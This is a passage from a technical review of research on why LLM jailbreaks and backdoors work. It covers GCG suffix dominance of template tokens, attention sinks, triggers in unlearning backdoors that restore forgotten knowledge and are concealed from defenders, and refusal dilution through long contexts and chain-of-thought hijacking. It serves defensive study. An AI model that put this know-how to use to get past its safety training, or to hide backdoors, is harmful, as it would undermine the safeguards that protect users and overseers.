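To measure how strongly a suffix dominates, the team needed something better than attention weights, which don't reflect how much a head copies from each token. Weights are especially likely to mislead for suffixes because, as *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports, suffix tokens are prone to becoming attention sinks.

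The dominance score measures the copied content instead. Take one template token at one layer. Adding up what all the heads copy to it from the suffix's tokens, weighted by attention, gives the suffix's contribution, a vector c. Doing the same for every token in the prompt gives the total attention output, a vector a. The score is the length of the suffix's contribution along the direction of the total:

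dominance = (c · a) / ‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The same formula works for the request or any other part of the prompt. The scores of all the parts add up to ‖a‖, so dividing them by ‖a‖ once more turns them into shares.

Suppose the vectors have only two components. The suffix contributes (8, 1), the request (−1, 3) and everything else (1, 2). The total is (8, 6), whose length is 10. The suffix's score is (8×8 + 1×6)/10 = 7, the request's is 1 and the remainder's is 2. The suffix supplies 70% of what this token receives, and with these same vectors that share would be 70% whether the suffix's attention weight was 70% or 30%.

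The score also accounts for cancellation. If two heads attend strongly to the suffix but copy opposite vectors from it, their attention weights add up while their contributions cancel out. The score is negative when the contribution from a group of tokens points against the overall output.

This measure has no connection to refusal, so a suffix could dominate the output with content that has no bearing on safety. It compares the suffix only with the attention output, leaving out what the residual stream already held and what the MLP adds next. It also attributes content to the token a head copied it from, even if that token had picked it up from another token. This last limitation matters little for suffixes, at least for the request, because the request comes before the suffix and can't have picked up anything from it.

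GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other types of suffix. Position alone evidently doesn't explain this dominance, although any text placed right before the template tokens might be expected to influence them. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the effect hijacking and describe GCG's version as aggressive and irregular.

*AttnGCG* (Wang et al., 2025) describes an earlier attack that directly rewarded attention to the suffix and raised success rates by about 7% on average in Llama-2 models and 10% in Gemma models.

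### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes that work on more requests, which they call more universal, also tend to be more dominant. At layer 20 of 26 in Gemma2-2B, the Spearman correlation between a suffix's dominance and the number of requests it worked on was 0.55, where 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

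A plausible explanation is that when most of what the template tokens receive comes from the suffix, their state is much the same whether the request is about fraud or explosives. A suffix that prevents refusal in one case would then tend to prevent it in the other. The model still needs information from the request to write a relevant answer, but the answer tokens can attend to the request directly.

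A correlation of 0.55 is moderate. Squared, it means that dominance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranks. Many suffixes must therefore be more or less universal than their dominance would predict.

There is some evidence that the relationship is causal. When researchers used this finding to improve the GCG search, the suffixes became up to five times as universal in some cases, with no extra computation. Suppressing the dominant contributions while the model ran at least halved attack success. The first result is harder to interpret, since a search that favours dominance may also change other properties of the suffixes. But attack success moved in the expected direction both when dominance was increased and when it was reduced, which would be a strange coincidence if dominance were only a by-product.

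The content that a suffix writes presumably matters as well as the amount. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) found three statistical predictors of whether a suffix will transfer to new cases: how strongly the request alone activates the model's refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the model away from that direction, and how far it moves the model in directions at right angles to refusal. Similarity in meaning between requests was only a weak predictor, which fits the idea that universal suffixes work largely regardless of the request's topic.

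The dominance score doesn't measure how strongly a suffix pushes the model away from refusal. Two suffixes can supply the same share of the attention output while one pushes twice as hard against refusal. This may partly explain why dominance alone predicts universality only moderately well. Ball and colleagues' first predictor also depends on the request, so no property of the suffix can capture it.

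### Newer and larger models

Gemma2-2B has about two billion parameters, far fewer than the best current chat models. The knockout and the patch require access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't repeat them on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

Some newer evidence suggests that suffixes still affect the template tokens in more recent open models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares the last template token before and after adding suffixes generated with a faster version of GCG. It uses a dictionary of directions in the model's internal space, each labelled with a concept, such as secret disclosure. In every model, the suffix shifted the token towards concepts opposed to safety before the model wrote anything. These concepts included generating harmful content and gaming the model that scores answers during training. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards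 fulfilling requests written in cipher, which fits a prompt made of a harmful request followed by gibberish.

This is also weak evidence on whether suffixes mainly add information or mainly draw attention away from the request. If a suffix only drew attention away, the last token's representation should come to resemble one from a bland, harmless prompt. A shift towards obeying a coded request looks more like information the suffix added. However, the labels are interpretations, and a shift along a direction doesn't prove that the model uses that direction to decide how to answer.

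Larger models may also be harder to attack in this way. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) found that smaller models remained vulnerable to suffix attacks while larger ones resisted them. The researchers had limited computing power, however, and a longer search might have succeeded against the larger models.

### Handwritten jailbreaks

Ben-Tov and colleagues' findings are also limited to one family of attacks. Handwritten jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios, dominated the template tokens much less than GCG suffixes did. These jailbreaks can also succeed, so strong dominance isn't necessary for a jailbreak. A defence that detects or suppresses such dominance might stop GCG but do little against handwritten jailbreaks.

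The attacks could still have a similar effect later in the model's computation. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) compared model activations across different classes of jailbreak. Applying a vector extracted from one class as a countermeasure also made other classes less effective, even when the prompts had little similarity in meaning. Effective jailbreaks also noticeably weakened the model's internal signal that the prompt was harmful. A role-play scenario and a GCG suffix might therefore both weaken this signal, the first by changing how the model interprets the request and the second by dominating the tokens that should have passed the signal on.

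That account doesn't entirely fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can lose its refusal signal while still representing a request as harmful. Which of the two happens may depend on the attack and on where in the prompt researchers measure. A GCG suffix can't alter the vectors of the request that precedes it, so any harmfulness signal at the end of the request must survive, and the suffix must act on later tokens. A role-play scenario usually starts before the request, so it could change how the model represents the request itself.

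### Adversarial text in front of the request

Position also matters for automatic attacks. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to produce adversarial prefixes, which come before the request, and compared them with ordinary suffixes. They tested 100 harmful requests on five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Neither position was better overall. Prefixes succeeded on 60% of requests in Qwen2.5-7B and suffixes on 45%, but in Mistral-7B prefixes succeeded on 71% and suffixes on 94%. In Llama-2-7B the rates were close, at 35% for prefixes and 40% for suffixes.

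The team then measured attention in successful attacks, averaging the weights that the first tokens of a compliant answer gave to the adversarial text and to the request. In Llama-2, suffixes received more attention than the request in the later layers, in line with Ben-Tov and colleagues' results. Prefixes, however, received less attention than the request in most layers, even though these attacks had also succeeded. The other models showed the same trend. Prefixes received more attention in earlier layers, but this only partly made up for the difference, and not in every case. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that attention is a short-sighted measure of which tokens matter, and suggest combining it with internal measures such as the refusal direction.

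Their result is a serious problem for detecting attacks by checking whether the model attends to the request, but less of a problem for the idea that attacks work through attention. When the adversarial text comes first, the request's tokens can attend to it, which changes their vectors. The answer can then attend mostly to the request and still be affected by the attack. Eddoubi and colleagues also used raw attention weights, and measured them at the answer instead of the template tokens. The dominance score wouldn't obviously have done better, though, since it would attribute everything copied from the altered request to the request. A fairer test would stop the request's tokens from attending to the prefix and check whether refusal returns.

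Some strings seem to work both before and after the request. Suffixes that GCG had found using Llama-2 defeated Vicuna-7B on 24% of requests when placed after the request, as usual. The rate rose to 73% when the team also tried them before the request and counted a success in either position. A second try alone would raise the rate somewhat, but hardly by that much. Much of the suffixes' success therefore came when they were placed before the request, where their effect can't depend on being next to the template tokens.

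### Where the misleading signal comes from

In all these experiments, the misleading content in the adversarial text is already in a form that can be copied. Something must first build that content, and research on safety classifiers suggests that it may not be attention.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at ICML 2026, examined how GCG suffixes fool four classifiers from the BERT family. BERT models are older and mostly smaller transformers that label text instead of writing it. The experimenters used activation patching and attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches at once from the model's gradients. In all four classifiers, they found that MLPs in the early layers first build the misleading signal at the suffix's tokens, and attention then carries it to the rest of the text. The keys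 at the suffix's tokens control this transfer.

Independent GCG searches produced suffixes that activated the same small set of MLP neurons. The experimenters interpreted what those neurons respond to and used this to write readable text that exploited the same weaknesses. The text also worked against NemoGuard safety monitors, which are about ten times as large. Ordinary words can therefore trigger the same features as the gibberish suffixes.

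In these classifiers, the MLPs make the error and attention spreads the resulting signal. Blocking attention or disabling the neurons that produce the signal would stop it from spreading. A defender who saw only the attention weights would find the suffix drawing heavy attention and might mistake the routing for the source of the failure.

The finding may not carry over to chat models. In BERT models, every token can read the whole text, so a suffix can alter the representations of the request's tokens, which only a prefix can do in a chat model. BERT models also output a single label instead of writing an answer, and they have no chat template tokens for a suffix to dominate. Still, Ben-Tov and colleagues' results don't rule out the same division of labour in chat models. The dominance score counts whatever the heads copy from the suffix, regardless of which component put it there, and by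 layer 20 of Gemma2-2B the suffix's tokens have already passed through about twenty MLPs.

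## Attention sinks in jailbreaks and backdoors

A meaningless token that receives heavy attention is called an attention sink, and it isn't necessarily a sign of an attack. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token, usually just a marker for the start of the text, often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Full stops, line breaks and the fixed tokens of the chat template can also become sinks.

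Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little information. One criterion they describe sums the attention each token receives and selects those whose total is many times the average, for example 1,000 times. Within one head, the attention each token gives sums to 1, so the average received is also 1, and a token in a 200-token prompt can receive at most 200. No token in a short jailbreak prompt could pass that threshold, so whether a suffix token counts as a sink depends partly on the cut-off researchers choose.

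### Why sinks form

The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 even when the text contains nothing the head responds to, so the leftover attention has to go somewhere. Models come to depend on the tokens that absorb it. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes models that produced gibberish in long conversations once the software dropped the oldest tokens to save memory. Permanently keeping the first four tokens solved the problem. Sinks appear even in small models, and Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that they emerge during pretraining, before any safety training.

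Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax attention needs a sink to perform some tasks. The proof uses a task that imitates real attention heads, such as one in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker, when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else.

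If a one-layer model gives some attention to an ordinary token when it should output zero, it must shrink that token's value almost to nothing. But the value is the same whichever token attends to it, so the model can't include that token in the average when the trigger arrives. The start marker has no content that the average needs, so its value can be zero. As the model's error approaches zero, its attention to the start marker must therefore approach 1 at every position without a trigger. In deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position. A model that uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, instead of softmax can do the task perfectly with no attention on the start marker.

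Almost any token can become a sink if it comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models. In each, more than 98% of the tokens developed extreme internal values when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers transform it in the same way in every prompt. An early MLP then makes a few of its coordinates extremely large. When the next layer rescales the vector to a standard length, those coordinates dominate the result, so the key is almost the same whatever the original token was. Heads can learn queries that match this key. Full stops and line breaks can develop extreme values in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

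### What sinks contribute

If a sink's value is zero, it works as a volume control. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a head's output is then

(1 − s) × the weighted average of the other tokens' values

where s is the sink's share of attention. A head that gives its sink 90% of its attention therefore runs at a tenth of its full strength. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value is close to zero in several ordinary models, and that setting it to exactly zero made little difference to performance. On this view, sinks are passive stores.

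Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that sinks actively cancel part of what a head takes in from irrelevant tokens. A head usually gives a little attention to many such tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the values of tokens after the first tend to point roughly the same way, with a cosine similarity of about +0.2 with one another, so these small contributions add up. The first token is the sink, and its value tends to point slightly against the others, with a similarity of about −0.2, which reduces the total. When Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the sink's value to zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse.

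They also found that a head's output is often smallest when the sink receives less than all of the attention. This is weaker evidence of opposition than the measured angles and the shrinking experiment, because their formula gives the same result without opposition. For example, if the sink's value has length 0.3 and the other tokens' average length is 1, the output is smallest at a sink share of about 88% when the cosine is −0.2, and at about 92% when the cosine is zero.

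The two accounts are compatible if the damage from removing the sink's value is consistent but small. Either way, attention weight is a poor predictor of what a sink does. Cunningham and Cirone found that it alone explained about 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution, compared with 45% for other tokens. Engineers can also use sinks to carry useful signals. *BOS Summary* (2026) edits a single sink position, which influences later tokens and so changes the model's behaviour.

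An empty sink in a jailbreak suffix would weaken everything a head copies, including any evidence of harm in the request. A sink with content could also push the model away from refusal. Srivastava and Panda's head-removal experiment suggests that weakening heads isn't always enough for a jailbreak, though a suffix may affect different heads from the ones they removed.

### Suffix tokens that become sinks

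*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, an ICML 2026 paper, links attention sinks in jailbreak suffixes to attack success. Strengthening the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. A 276% rise multiplies the success rate by 3.76, so the attack that improved this much must have started below 27%. The abstract doesn't give baseline rates, name the models or attacks, or explain how the experimenters changed the sinks' influence.

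The method of scaling matters for the same reason as in the knockout experiments. A fall in attack success would show that the sinks' content mattered, but only if the request's share of attention stayed the same. Experimenters can keep that share the same by shrinking the sinks' values and leaving the attention weights alone.

The paper's explanation favours content. In its account, the sinks add small changes along the refusal direction that weaken refusal and accumulate from layer to layer. Small changes can matter because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful request would build up a refusal signal of 10 units, and that the suffix's sinks subtract half a unit in each of 16 layers. Only 2 units would remain, although each layer removed just a twentieth of the original signal. A detector that examined one layer at a time could easily miss this.

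This explanation fits poorly with the definition of a sink, because a token that receives heavy attention and overturns a refusal contributes a lot, at least to that decision. The token may still contribute little to each layer's output, which would fit the accumulation account. But small contributions at each layer wouldn't explain the high dominance scores that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured for GCG suffixes at a single layer. Perhaps only some suffix tokens are sinks, and others supply most of the content.

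It also isn't clear that these tokens are effective because they are sinks. Strengthening any influential part of a suffix might help an attack. A useful control would scale non-sink suffix tokens by a comparable amount.

Another possible test comes from *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which studies tokens other than the first that become sinks in later layers. Replacing such a token's early internal values with those of an average ordinary token often stopped the sink from forming. An experimenter could do the same to suffix tokens that become sinks and, separately, to suffix tokens that don't. Because the replacement also removes the token's content, a return to refusal would be evidence that the sinks matter only if it happened more often when the sink tokens were replaced.

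### Triggers that restore forgotten knowledge

Sinks also feature in attacks on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something, such as a copyrighted book or hazardous biology. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how a dishonest provider could secretly train the model during unlearning to keep the knowledge whenever a chosen phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds in during training. The model passes the usual tests of forgetting because they don't include the trigger.

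Shang and colleagues ran their main experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned the Harry Potter books. They used separate scores for knowledge of the books and for how closely the model reproduced the text. They trained separate backdoored models with the trigger at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and tested each with the trigger in the same position as in training.

| Model | Knowledge, no trigger | Knowledge, with trigger | Verbatim text, no trigger | Verbatim text, with trigger |
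|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.8 | 46.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Ordinary unlearning | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Backdoor, trigger at start | 24.4 | 55.5 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Backdoor, trigger in middle | 29.7 | 30.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Backdoor, trigger at end | 37.9 | 17.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The model with the trigger at the start is almost indistinguishable from one unlearned without a backdoor until the trigger appears. Its knowledge score then rises above the original model's, so the extra training may have reinforced the knowledge as well as preserved it. Triggers in the middle or at the end restored almost none of the text. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern for verbatim text with two other triggers, one of them a string of meaningless symbols.

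The attack also worked on hazardous biology questions, though less completely. Zephyr-7B answered 67.1% of them correctly before unlearning. With one unlearning method, the backdoored version scored 31.6% without the trigger and 58.1% with it. With another, the trigger raised accuracy from 29.1% to only 38.7%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B originally scored 80.5%. With the first method, its backdoored version scored 34.6% without the trigger and 69.8% with it.

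Shang and colleagues argue that the trigger's position matters because of attention sinks, which they locate in the first eight tokens. Backdoor training markedly increased attention to a trigger at the start, but had much less effect on attention to one in the middle. When they blocked all attention to the first eight tokens, verbatim recovery fell from 90.7 to 0.1, while the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep fell only from 60.5 to 58.0.

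This test does not settle whether the backdoor depends on sinks, because the trigger is among those tokens. Blocking attention to them hides the trigger from the rest of the prompt, which would disable the backdoor even if sinks played no part in it. Knowledge recovery also fell less, from 55.5 to 40.8, and the score without the trigger rose from 24.4 to 32.9. The block therefore interfered with the forgetting as well as the recovery.

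Moving the trigger provides better evidence. Putting three irrelevant tokens in front of it cut verbatim recovery from 90.7 to 1.4, whereas small changes to its wording left recovery at about 89. Position therefore matters more than exact wording. But a shift of three tokens leaves part of the trigger within the first eight positions, so the model may have learned to respond to the trigger only in the exact position it always had in training. Early placement might also help simply because a trigger can influence only later tokens, so it can affect the whole question from the start but none of it from the end.

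The trigger's position doesn't matter equally for all backdoors. When Shang and colleagues built ordinary backdoors into Llama-2-7B-Chat, with no unlearning, triggers worked about equally well at the start, middle and end of the prompt. In a task that made the model refuse on cue, the triggers worked in 98% to 100% of cases. Shang and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses the route to the knowledge, and that only a trigger aligned with sinks can keep it open. To separate the effect of sinks from that of early placement, researchers could train a backdoor with the trigger at a sink later in the prompt, such as a full stop. If the sink matters, the trigger should work much better there than at a nearby ordinary token.

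Backdoor training also enlarged the values at sink positions, which are small in an ordinary model. The larger values could allow the sinks to carry the trigger's signal. Shang and colleagues then added a training term that kept the size of these values close to normal. The term improved forgetting without the trigger for all three triggers tested, but it clearly improved verbatim recovery for only one. Its main benefit to the attacker seems to be concealment, since a defender who looked only for unusually large values at sink positions could miss the backdoor.

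### Would removing sinks remove the weakness?

In both lines of work, tokens that should carry little information end up influencing what the model says. The mechanisms may have less in common than the shared word suggests. A jailbreak suffix works on a model nobody has tampered with, and its tokens come late in the prompt, where they can't become sinks merely by being first. The unlearning backdoor requires control over training, and it failed when the trigger came last. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* also has evidence from scaling the sinks' influence up and down, whereas Shang and colleagues' blocking test can't separate the sink from the trigger. (*Surgery* (2026), a defence against harmful fine-tuning, uses a different link between sinks and safety, based on how sink attention differs between harmful and refusal data.)

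Other backdoors work without an obvious sink. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces one that makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. Early heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the sequence, the signal passes through the middle layers at that position, and the final MLP turns it into French. Disrupting that position stopped the trigger but also damaged the model's abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun et al., 2026) studies the same kind of backdoor and compares the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. It reports three to six shared heads, depending on the model. Backdoors can evidently use whatever routes the model already has, including sinks.

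Some developers have already changed how sinks work, for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS adds a learned number, b, to the softmax calculation:

weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / (Σ exp(xⱼ) + exp(b))

Here xᵢ is the token's attention score, and the sum runs over all the tokens the head can read. The extra term absorbs attention but has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output. An attacker can't put a trigger there because the term isn't a position in the text.

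The built-in sink doesn't stop added text from competing with the request, however. In the earlier worked example, the request had weight 6, the rest of the prompt 2 and the suffix 24. If the built-in sink has weight 8, the suffix cuts the request's share of attention from 37.5% to 15%, a factor of 2.5 instead of the factor of 4 without a sink. An ordinary first-token sink with weight 8 would reduce the suffix's effect just as much, so replacing it with a built-in one wouldn't protect the request's share any better.

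In gated attention, a learned gate outside softmax multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the attending token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that gating reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% while improving performance. The Qwen3-Next model uses this design. In their own 7-billion-parameter models, Sun and colleagues found that a gate for each head reduced their measure of how common sinks were from 46.0% to 6.4%, with no loss in how well the models predicted text.

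The gate would make it harder for an attack to rely on the model's tendency to send spare attention to sinks. But each head still uses softmax, so a suffix token that matches the query well can take attention from the request. A suffix that alters the reading token in early layers could also change that token's gates in later layers. Removing softmax wouldn't prevent every kind of dilution either. In Ran-Milo's ReLU version, one high score doesn't lower the other tokens' scores, but the method divides every score by the number of tokens, so a long enough addition still weakens each of them.

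Removing sinks would probably close some routes and leave others open, but nobody seems to have tested this with jailbreaks. Qiu and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without gates on the same amount of text. Researchers could give such a pair the same safety training, then run a new suffix search against each model with the same computing budget. Reusing old suffixes would be misleading, since they might fail on the gated model only because they weren't optimised against it. If the new search succeeded about as often on both models, sinks would be a convenient but unnecessary route for these attacks.

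## How long contexts and long reasoning weaken refusal

Any added text competes with the rest of the context for attention, even if it isn't specially optimised to do so. Current models process a lot of text, including long documents, long conversations and their own reasoning. If harmless text alone can draw enough attention away from a harmful request, refusal should weaken as the context grows.

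A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one token's attention score is 5 above that of every other token, which makes its unnormalised weight e^5, or about 148 times theirs. Among 250 tokens, its share of the head's attention is

148 / (148 + 249) ≈ 37%

Among 32,000 tokens, it is

148 / (148 + 31,999) ≈ 0.5%

To keep 37% of the attention in the longer text, the token would need a score 9.9 above the rest. This example assumes that all the added tokens score the same and that scores stay fixed as the text grows. Either assumption may fail in a trained model, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

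### Unsafe passages in long documents

The most detailed measurements come from tests of guard models, also called guardrails. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took unsafe samples from existing benchmarks and surrounded each with Wikipedia passages that a set of guardrails had rated harmless, for a total length of about 250 to 32,000 words. They tested 15 guardrails, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting.

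On average, the guardrails caught 76% of the unsafe samples at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. Their accuracy on safe samples barely changed. The drop varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard-7B fell from 86% to almost zero. Part of WildGuard's drop came from invalid verdicts, which made up about 40% of its outputs at the longest length and which the team counted as wrong.

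Adding text to an unsafe sample makes the document longer and also reduces the proportion of it that is unsafe. To separate the two effects, the team filled the whole length with copies of the unsafe sample. The catch rate then fell from 85% to 68%, a loss of 18 points instead of 51. Repetition therefore removed about two-thirds of the loss, and the rest seems to come from length itself. This test may understate the effect of length, though, because repetition also gives the guardrail many more chances to notice the unsafe text.

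Chen and colleagues then examined six guardrails at the last token of the input, where the model produces its verdict. Averaged over all heads and layers, attention to the unsafe sample fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs. That is far less than the factor of about 80 in the worked example, so trained heads must be fairly good at ignoring filler. The gap between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. When copies of the unsafe sample filled the input, attention to it didn't fall and the gap showed no general decline. Attention and the score gap remained correlated (0.65) after Chen and colleagues controlled for length, but they say this isn't strict evidence of causation.

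They also ran two interventions on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 words, where the six guardrails caught 47.8% of unsafe samples. The first hid part of the input from attention. Hiding the filler raised the catch rate to 70.2%, while hiding the unsafe sample and leaving an equal amount of filler visible lowered it to 24.0%. Since the guardrails still flagged some inputs with nothing unsafe in view, some of the original 47.8% were probably flagged by chance. The second intervention multiplied the last token's attention to the unsafe sample in the 5% of heads that most consistently picked it out. An eightfold boost raised the catch rate by 6.4 points, but the same boost in random heads did not help.

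Attention to the unsafe text therefore has a causal effect, but the boost recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler did. One reason may be that it changed only what the last token read, and only in a few heads. It couldn't undo the filler's earlier effects, such as those on the unsafe sample's own tokens, which can attend to any filler before them. (The team also turned its diagnosis into two defences, one that splits long inputs into chunks and one that sharpens attention in these heads.)

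### Length or competition?

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested the effects of length and content separately in a simpler task. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question asking for the code. Liu filled the rest with either neutral text (such as random words or one repeated sentence) or more sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

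Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly at lengths up to 32,000 tokens when the text was neutral, but only 11% to 21% at 8,000 tokens and above when it contained competing sentences. Sentences that contradicted the right answer caused most of the drop. In shorter texts, five small models were 97% to 100% accurate without a contradiction and 25% to 52% accurate with at least one.

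Softmax can produce this pattern. If the right token's score is 12 above the rest instead of 5, it keeps 84% of the attention among 32,000 tokens. Replacing one neutral token with a rival that has the same score as the right token lowers the right token's share to 46%, a larger loss than all the neutral text causes.

Liu also measured how much attention the correct sentence received from the eight heads that attended to it most in a short text. Across 126,473 trials, this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention fell to about 35%, and then rose steeply. If refusal has a similar threshold, a model could lose much of its attention to a harmful request and still refuse.

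Liu didn't intervene on attention to the correct sentence, and notes that the evidence is predictive rather than causal. The task also exaggerates how much competition hurts performance, because when a text gives the river two codes, even a model that read every sentence perfectly would have to guess.

The guardrails lost about 50 points when the filler was Wikipedia text that contradicted nothing, which seems to conflict with Liu's result. This may be because Liu's question names the river, so a head can match it closely, whereas a guardrail must detect anything unsafe. The guardrail's query probably matches its target less well, which would leave a smaller gap in scores between the target and the filler. Filler on the same topic as the unsafe sample doesn't seem to compete more strongly. Chen and colleagues found that it did 2 to 4 points less damage on average than unrelated filler. For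 refusal, a strong competitor might be text that gives the model something else to respond to.

### Attention as a jailbreak develops

Jailbreaks can reduce attention to a request without making the prompt longer. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) define the attention rate as the attention a head gives the harmful request when the jailbreak text is present, divided by the attention it gives the same request alone. They measured it at the last input token for 100 harmful requests in Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

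During a GCG search, the rate fell in all four models. In Gemma2-9B, the median over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. The suffix stayed 60 tokens long, so the change must come from its content. For a head with those two rates, the competition formula implies that the suffix's total weight grew from 0.25 to 2.3 times that of the rest of the prompt. If the query stays the same, the suffix's weight grew roughly ninefold.

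The team found the same trend for AutoDAN, which refines readable jailbreak templates, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts many example exchanges before the request. These attacks don't provide a convenient series of steps from failure to success, so the team replaced random portions of finished jailbreaks with the letter x. As they left more of the jailbreak intact, its success rate rose and attention to the request fell.

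These results are observational, because Hu and colleagues didn't reduce attention themselves on a prompt that the model would otherwise refuse, although they later tested a defence that sharpens attention. Ordinary meaningful text might also draw more attention than a row of x's. A comparison with harmless text of the same length would show how much of the fall is specific to jailbreaks.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) measures how closely a model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests during role-play matches the one it makes without role-play. When role-play defeated refusal, the match was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, the match at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. Role-play therefore leaves most of the harm signal at the request intact, and the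 signal weakens by the start of the answer. Reduced attention to the request would produce this pattern, but the researchers don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

### Long reasoning

Reasoning models lengthen their own context by writing a chain of thought before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a jailbreak that makes a model reason at length about something harmless. Tested on 100 harmful requests, it had success rates of 94% to 100% against four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

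To find out why, the team varied the length of the harmless reasoning in Qwen3-14B. As it grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, harmful requests activated the refusal direction less at the last token, especially in late layers. Activation for harmless requests changed little. For lengths from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the team also measured the ratio of attention on the harmful request to attention on the harmless part of the prompt. This ratio fell as the reasoning grew longer, mostly in layers 15 to 35 of 40.

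The team calls the effect "refusal dilution", but pure dilution would shrink every earlier share of attention by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged. Because the ratio fell, the last token must have come to give more weight to the harmless part of the prompt relative to the harmful request. That would make sense after thousands of tokens of reasoning about the harmless part, and it looks more like competition for attention than an effect of length. Dilution may also be happening, but this ratio can't detect it.

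The team then selected 60 heads whose ratio fell most consistently as reasoning grew. Disabling six of them weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads. These heads evidently support refusal, but the team removed their output instead of restoring their attention to the harmful request, so the experiment doesn't establish that the loss of attention made the jailbreak work.

The behavioural evidence on reasoning length is also mixed. s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when limited to almost no reasoning, 51% at its natural reasoning length and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. In GPT-5-mini, however, the jailbreak succeeded on 72%, 76% and 68% of 50 requests at minimal, low and high reasoning effort, a difference of at most four requests.

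Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, describe a more abrupt failure. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal state and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high until the fixed template tokens that end the reasoning, where it dropped sharply. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. The team traced the drop to a small number of attention heads whose outputs lower the predicted chance of refusal at those tokens. Disabling about 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%.

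Both accounts can be right. Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured only the last token in runs of different lengths, so they couldn't tell whether the signal faded gradually within a run or collapsed at the end. Yin, Leong and colleagues also found that cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller, so length matters in both cases. But their classifier learned from harmful requests that the model refused and ordinary chats that it answered, so it may partly detect a harmful topic rather than refusal. A high score during the reasoning could mean that the model has detected harm but is not about to refuse.

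Reasoning can also strengthen refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse refusals in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model by altering its activations. They succeeded in 39% of cases when they kept the original chain of thought and 70% when they removed it. When the model wrote a new chain under the same alteration, the rate was 94%. Unlike a chain about something unrelated, a chain that supports refusal gives the final tokens another source of refusal signal to attend to.

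Refusal may depend on attention to text that contains no harmful words. When reasoning is turned off, the template for some models still contains an empty reasoning section. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified heads that attend strongly to this section when the request is harmful. Intervening on these heads confirmed that they support refusal.

### The fading influence of a system prompt

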